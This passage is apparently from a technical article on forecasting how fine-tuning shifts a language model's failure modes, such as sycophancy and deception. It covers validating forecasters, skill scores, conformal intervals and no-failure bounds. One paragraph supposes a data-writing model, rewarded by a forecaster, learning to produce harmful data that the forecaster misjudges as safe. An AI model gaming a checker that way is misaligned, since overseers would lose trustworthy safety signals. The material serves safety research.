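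The test compares the service's answers with those of a suspected base model and of several unrelated models. The unrelated models are needed because any two competent models will agree on many easy tokens. Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, the service's next token matches the suspected base model's 62% of the time and the closest unrelated model's 50% of the time. If the two shares are treated as independent, the 12-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

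On benchmarks with more than 600 models of at most 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the links the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. A model trained on another model's answers might also resemble it without sharing its weights, and the match would then be misleading for predicting side effects such as subliminal learning.

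## Validating a predictor and stating what it guarantees

Before relying on any of these predictors, a developer needs to know how wrong it is likely to be on a new fine-tuning run. The developer can test this directly by forecasting some new runs, then doing them and comparing the results. Mathematical guarantees can add to this test, but each one holds only under assumptions that fine-tuning can easily violate.

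### Forecast first, then train

The developer first freezes the predictor by saving its code and coefficients, along with the test prompts, the judge and the cut-off score. They then record a forecast and an interval for every planned run, with a timestamp that nobody can change. They train the models only after recording these forecasts. They can improve the predictor after seeing the results, but they need new runs to test the improved version.

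Test results can still leak into a predictor indirectly. The benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tests whether a forecaster can predict if fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase one of 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy or deception. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and clearly larger than the same model's drift after training on six harmless datasets. This comparison removes the general effect of fine-tuning. But one of the six was also a test dataset, so test results slightly influenced the thresholds. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the thresholds without it, 8 of the 426 correct answers in the test set changed, and their forecaster ranked the cases about as well as before.

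### Errors that accumulate

In free simulation, each prediction starts from the previous prediction instead of a measurement, so errors accumulate. Let r be the one-step error and e the error of the simulation. For a one-state predictor with a fitted fading coefficient â,

e(k+1) = â e(k) + r(k+1).

A constant one-step error therefore builds up to r/(1 − â), which is ten times r when â = 0.9.

Suppose a developer fits the running example with small errors, getting 0.9 instead of 0.8 and 0.25 instead of 0.3. The table shows the forecasts for training on type 1 data only.

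| Block | True rate | One-step prediction | Free simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 17.9% | 21.1% |
| 20 | 18.8% | 20.4% | 32.1% |

The one-step predictions look acceptable throughout. The simulation looks even better at block 5, because its early errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel, but by block 20 it is badly wrong. Held-out runs should therefore be at least as long as the runs the developer wants to forecast.

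### Four levels of held-out run

| What is new | What stays the same | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Data, recipe and base model | Forecasts for repeats of a known run |
| Mixture | Data types, recipe and base model | Forecasts for other doses and combinations |
| Data type | Recipe and base model | Screening of unfamiliar data |
| Base model | Data and recipe | Use on the next model |

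Predicting the result of the same run with a new seed is the easiest test, and the variation between seeds limits how accurate any predictor can be. If repeats of the same run differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, no forecast made before training can have a typical error below 0.2.

For the harder levels, the developer has to keep related runs on the same side of the split, because a random split makes the test too easy.

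Chen and colleagues combined the two hardest levels by fitting their forecaster to 12 weaker models and testing it on the five strongest, using only datasets that were also new to it. In their method, a language model reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes towards each failure mode. The highest of these ratings measures how broadly the data might corrupt the model. For each failure mode, a logistic regression combines its own rating and the highest rating with how often it emerged in earlier runs and how often the target model already shows it.

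The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Models asked directly for a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The published standard error of 0.03 is probably too small, because it treats the 426 questions as independent. They come from only 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets, and six of those datasets are versions of one chat corpus. It is somewhat reassuring that random splits, which also held out both models and datasets, gave an AUROC near 0.80.

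### Baselines and a skill score

A small error means little until the developer compares it with the error of a simple alternative. A skill score, like the one that Zhao and colleagues used for training curves, does this:

skill = 1 − (predictor's error) / (baseline's error).

Negative skill means the baseline was more accurate. The table shows skill for four invented held-out runs, calculated from the sum of squared errors in log-odds. The pilot trains on a tenth of the data and extrapolates.

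| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Squared error | Predictor's skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shift | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | | |
| Predictor | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.17 | |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 0.95 |
| Average past change | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Short pilot run | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.07 | −1.43 |

Reporting only the skill of 0.95 would be accurate but misleading. This developer would do better to run the pilot, unless there are too many candidate datasets to pilot each one.

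For yes-or-no forecasts, the usual error measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Chen and colleagues report 0.134 for their forecaster. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill, the fraction by which it reduces the baseline's error, is 0.46. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 cases, or 22.3%, so always forecasting "no increase" scores 0.223, for a skill of 0.40. Always forecasting 22.3% scores 0.223 × 0.777 = 0.173, for a skill of 0.23. This last baseline is strict, since nobody knows the share in advance, but it best shows how well the forecaster distinguishes between cases.

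The same calculation shows that a predictor can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the four numbers that go into the regression, it had nearly the same AUROC (0.785) but a Brier score of 0.206, which is a skill of −0.19 against a constant prediction of 22.3%. Its ranking was useful, but a developer would have had more accurate probabilities by predicting 22.3% for every case.

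The regression also outperformed a majority vote among weaker models that had already trained on the same data, which is a kind of pilot run. The baselines don't include a short training run of the target model itself, which would probably be harder to beat.

### Testing the residuals

Residuals are the measured values minus the predicted ones. If the predictor is right, they should contain only noise. A correlation between successive residuals suggests a missing state, and a correlation with earlier doses of one data type suggests a wrong coefficient for that type. With N independent residuals, chance correlations have a standard error of about 1/√N, so with 40 residuals a correlation beyond ±0.31 deserves attention. A developer who checks many correlations should expect about one in 20 to exceed that threshold by chance.

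Sampling noise complicates this test for behaviour rates. Suppose the predictor is exactly right and each measurement has an independent sampling error ε(k). A one-step prediction starts from a noisy measurement, so its residual is

ε(k+1) − a ε(k).

Successive residuals share one of these errors with opposite signs, so their correlation is −a/(1 + a²). For a = 0.8, this is −0.49, and the standard test would reject even a perfect predictor. Residuals from free simulation avoid this problem if sampling is the only source of noise. If training is also noisy, the developer needs a method that models both kinds of noise, such as a Kalman filter.

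If sampling error alone explains the residuals, the average square should be close to 1 after each residual is divided by its sampling standard error. An average of 4 means that something other than sampling is causing most of the error. If all the residuals within a run have the same sign, but the sign differs between repeats of that run, the cause is probably the random seed.

### Error bounds for fitted coefficients

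Control theory has theorems that limit how far fitted coefficients can be from the true ones after a finite amount of data. A current result comes from Zhou and Tu (2026), in *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification*. They study the system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + w(k), where w is noise, and estimate A by least squares from m runs of T steps each. With enough data, the expected squared error, added up over all the entries of A, is at most slightly more than

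tr(Σ) tr(Γ⁻¹) / (mT).

Here Σ is the covariance of the noise, Γ is the average covariance of the state, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the state hardly moves in some direction, Γ⁻¹ is large and so is the error. Earlier bounds could overstate the squared error by a factor equal to the number of state variables.

For a single state and long runs, the expression reduces to (1 − a²)/(mT). With a = 0.8 and 40 steps in total, the standard error is √(0.36/40) = 0.095, so a rough 95% range for a is 0.614 to 0.986. The long-run effect of a constant dose is proportional to 1/(1 − a), which rises from less than 3 to about 70 over that range. A reasonably tight bound on a coefficient can therefore still allow a wide range of long-run forecasts.

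The theorem assumes that the system is linear, that the experimenter measures the whole state exactly, and that the noise is independent, averages zero and rarely takes extreme values. The system must also be stable, or the number of runs must exceed a multiple of the number of state variables. Other work relaxes some of these conditions:

- *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) allows more extreme noise, but still requires a stable system and persistent excitation.
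- *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) covers nonlinear systems whose unknown coefficients enter linearly. With independent random inputs, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.
- *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives bounds for bilinear systems. Simfluence's equation has a similar form, though applying the bounds to it is an inference.

All these theorems assume that the real system has the same form as the fitted equation. Nobody has shown that this holds for fine-tuning. If the form is wrong, more data only brings the coefficients closer to the best fit that form allows, which still differs from the real system.

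### Intervals from held-out runs

Split conformal prediction makes no assumption about the equations. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, its intervals are valid even for a terrible predictor, though they will then be very wide. The developer keeps n calibration runs out of the fitting, records the absolute error of the forecast for each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For an interval that should hold with probability 1 − α, they take the error at position

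k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and add it to and subtract it from the new forecast.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. The proof assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

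The position k can't be greater than n, because there are only n errors to choose from. This requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration runs and a 95% interval at least 19. With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes, so the interval excludes no values.

With exactly nine runs, the largest error sets the width of the 90% interval. If that error is 0.62 in log-odds and the forecast for the running example is a shift of 1.0, the interval is 0.38 to 1.62, or a rate between 7.1% and 21.0%. With 19 runs, the 90% interval uses the second-largest error, so a single outlier no longer sets the width.

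The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. The true coverage depends on which nine independent runs are in the calibration set, and the chance that it is below x is x⁹. So about 13% of developers who follow this procedure with nine runs will get intervals that cover less than 80% of future runs. With 99 runs, the standard deviation of the coverage falls from 9 percentage points to 3.

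Repeated runs on the same dataset can make a calibration set look larger than it is. Nine runs, from three datasets with three seeds each, give only three examples of how well the predictor works on a new dataset. Three examples support at most a 75% interval.

The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of data separately. If 90% of datasets are harmless and easy to forecast, a predictor's intervals could miss the results for every harmful dataset and still have 90% coverage. Nor does the guarantee apply to several forecasts jointly. When the calibration set is large, the chance that ten independent runs all fall within their 90% intervals is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To cover several behaviours in one run, the developer can use the largest error across the behaviours as that run's score. The resulting intervals then have the stated probability of all holding at once.

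### When no failure appears

A test may find no bad answers at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the judge finds no bad answers among 300, the upper bound on the rate of bad answers is 1.0%. Showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 answers without a bad one. If the judge catches only 90% of bad answers, the bound for 300 answers rises to 1.1%.

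The sample size should count whatever the guarantee covers, such as seeds or prompts. Three hundred answers from one fine-tuned model can put an upper bound on how often that model shows the behaviour, but they give almost no information about models trained with other seeds. If a developer trains 22 models with different seeds and none shows the behaviour, up to 13% of future seeds could still produce it. Similarly, ten answers to each of 30 prompts make 300 answers but a sample of only 30 prompts. If none of those answers shows the behaviour, the developer can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of similar prompts reliably trigger it.

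### What breaks the guarantees

Runs on a new type of data are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. They can also push the model in directions that no earlier run pushed it, and past runs don't determine how it responds in those directions. Ulusarslan and colleagues prove this for linear systems.

**Changing the optimiser or training recipe** replaces the system that the developer identified. A side effect can nearly disappear under another recipe, as Feng and colleagues found for subliminal learning.

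A guarantee covers only the behaviours that were measured. An interval for dishonesty does not bound sycophancy, and a model with no failures on one rubric can have many on another. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can tamper with a model in a way that ordinary queries cannot feasibly detect.

The easiest mistake is to rely on a predictor's usual coverage for data chosen by its forecasts, because choosing data is the main reason to build a predictor. Suppose the true shifts of candidate datasets average 1.0 in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the forecasts have independent errors, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. If everything is normally distributed, an interval of ±0.82 around the forecast contains the true shift for 90% of the datasets. Suppose the developer then forecasts 100 datasets and trains on the one with the lowest forecast.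 On average that forecast is about −0.8, which would lower a behaviour's rate from 5% to 2.4%. The actual shift averages about +0.1, which raises the rate to 5.6%. The lowest forecast is usually low partly because its error is negative, so the 90% interval now contains the true shift only a little over 40% of the time.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to restore the guarantee by calibrating only on cases that the same rule would have selected. If the rule is to train whenever the forecast is below a threshold, the developer needs nine past runs below that threshold for a 90% interval. If the rule is to take the best of 100, the developer needs nine earlier rounds of the same choice. Choosing between two predictors by their errors on the calibration runs also voids the guarantee, so the developer needs separate runs for that choice.

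An automated search makes the problem worse, because it can select for a scorer's mistakes. Ye and colleagues planned for this when they built their collection of datasets with surprising side effects. Their search used a small model to judge whether each behaviour had appeared. When a stronger model that the search had never used graded the same answers, only 6,575 of the 9,119 datasets still passed. Chen and colleagues suggest using a forecaster as the reward for a model that writes training data. That model would be rewarded for writing harmful data that the forecaster wrongly predicts is safe.

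Their own filtering experiment, which used the forecasts to remove suspicious rows from a chat dataset, shows a milder form of the risk. On the multiple-choice questions that also define the forecaster's training labels, training on data filtered this way added the least misalignment for all four models tested, with one tie. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the added misalignment was 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped.

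### Ranking without a guarantee

These problems may matter little if the predictor only has to decide which datasets to test first. In the selection example, the forecast for the chosen dataset was far too optimistic, but the dataset's average rate of 5.6% was still much better than the 12.5% for a typical candidate. A method can also predict the direction of a change correctly but get its size badly wrong. Wang and colleagues added a dataset's average activation to Qwen2.5-32B before fine-tuning and forecast that the model would name the panda as its favourite animal 23.2% of the time. After fine-tuning, the rate was 63.4%.

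But a ranking also needs evidence, because the same method ranked four other datasets by their effect on safety in almost the reverse of the actual order. Even a good ranking places many failures low in the list. If the forecasts for harmful and harmless cases followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that testing the riskiest 30% of cases finds about 64% of the failures. That is about twice as many as testing a random 30% would find, but it still misses more than a third.

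A predictor's ranking can help decide which datasets to test first, but it doesn't justify skipping tests. A sensible compromise is to test all the high-ranked datasets and a random sample of the low-ranked ones. If 22 randomly chosen low-ranked datasets turn out clean, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 13% of that group is harmful, without assuming anything about the predictor. A stricter limit requires a larger sample.

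### A template for an honest claim

The entries below are invented, but each line is something that a reader would need in order to check the claim.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting model | One named checkpoint, with its version or hash |
| Recipe | Rank-16 LoRA, AdamW, learning rate 0.0001, batches of 32 |
| Data range | Mixtures of types 1 and 2 at any dose, and no other types |
| How the data were chosen | Before anyone saw the forecasts |
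| Behaviours | Dishonest answers to 400 fixed prompts, with a named judge and cut-off |
| Horizon | 20 blocks of 50 steps, simulated from the start |
| Error | 90% interval of ±0.45 in log-odds, from 19 held-out mixtures with one run each |
| Skill | 0.6 against the average past change, 0.1 against a pilot run |
| Not tested | Other base models, other data types, conversations longer than one turn |
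| Date | Forecasts registered on 1 December 2026, runs finished on 4 December |
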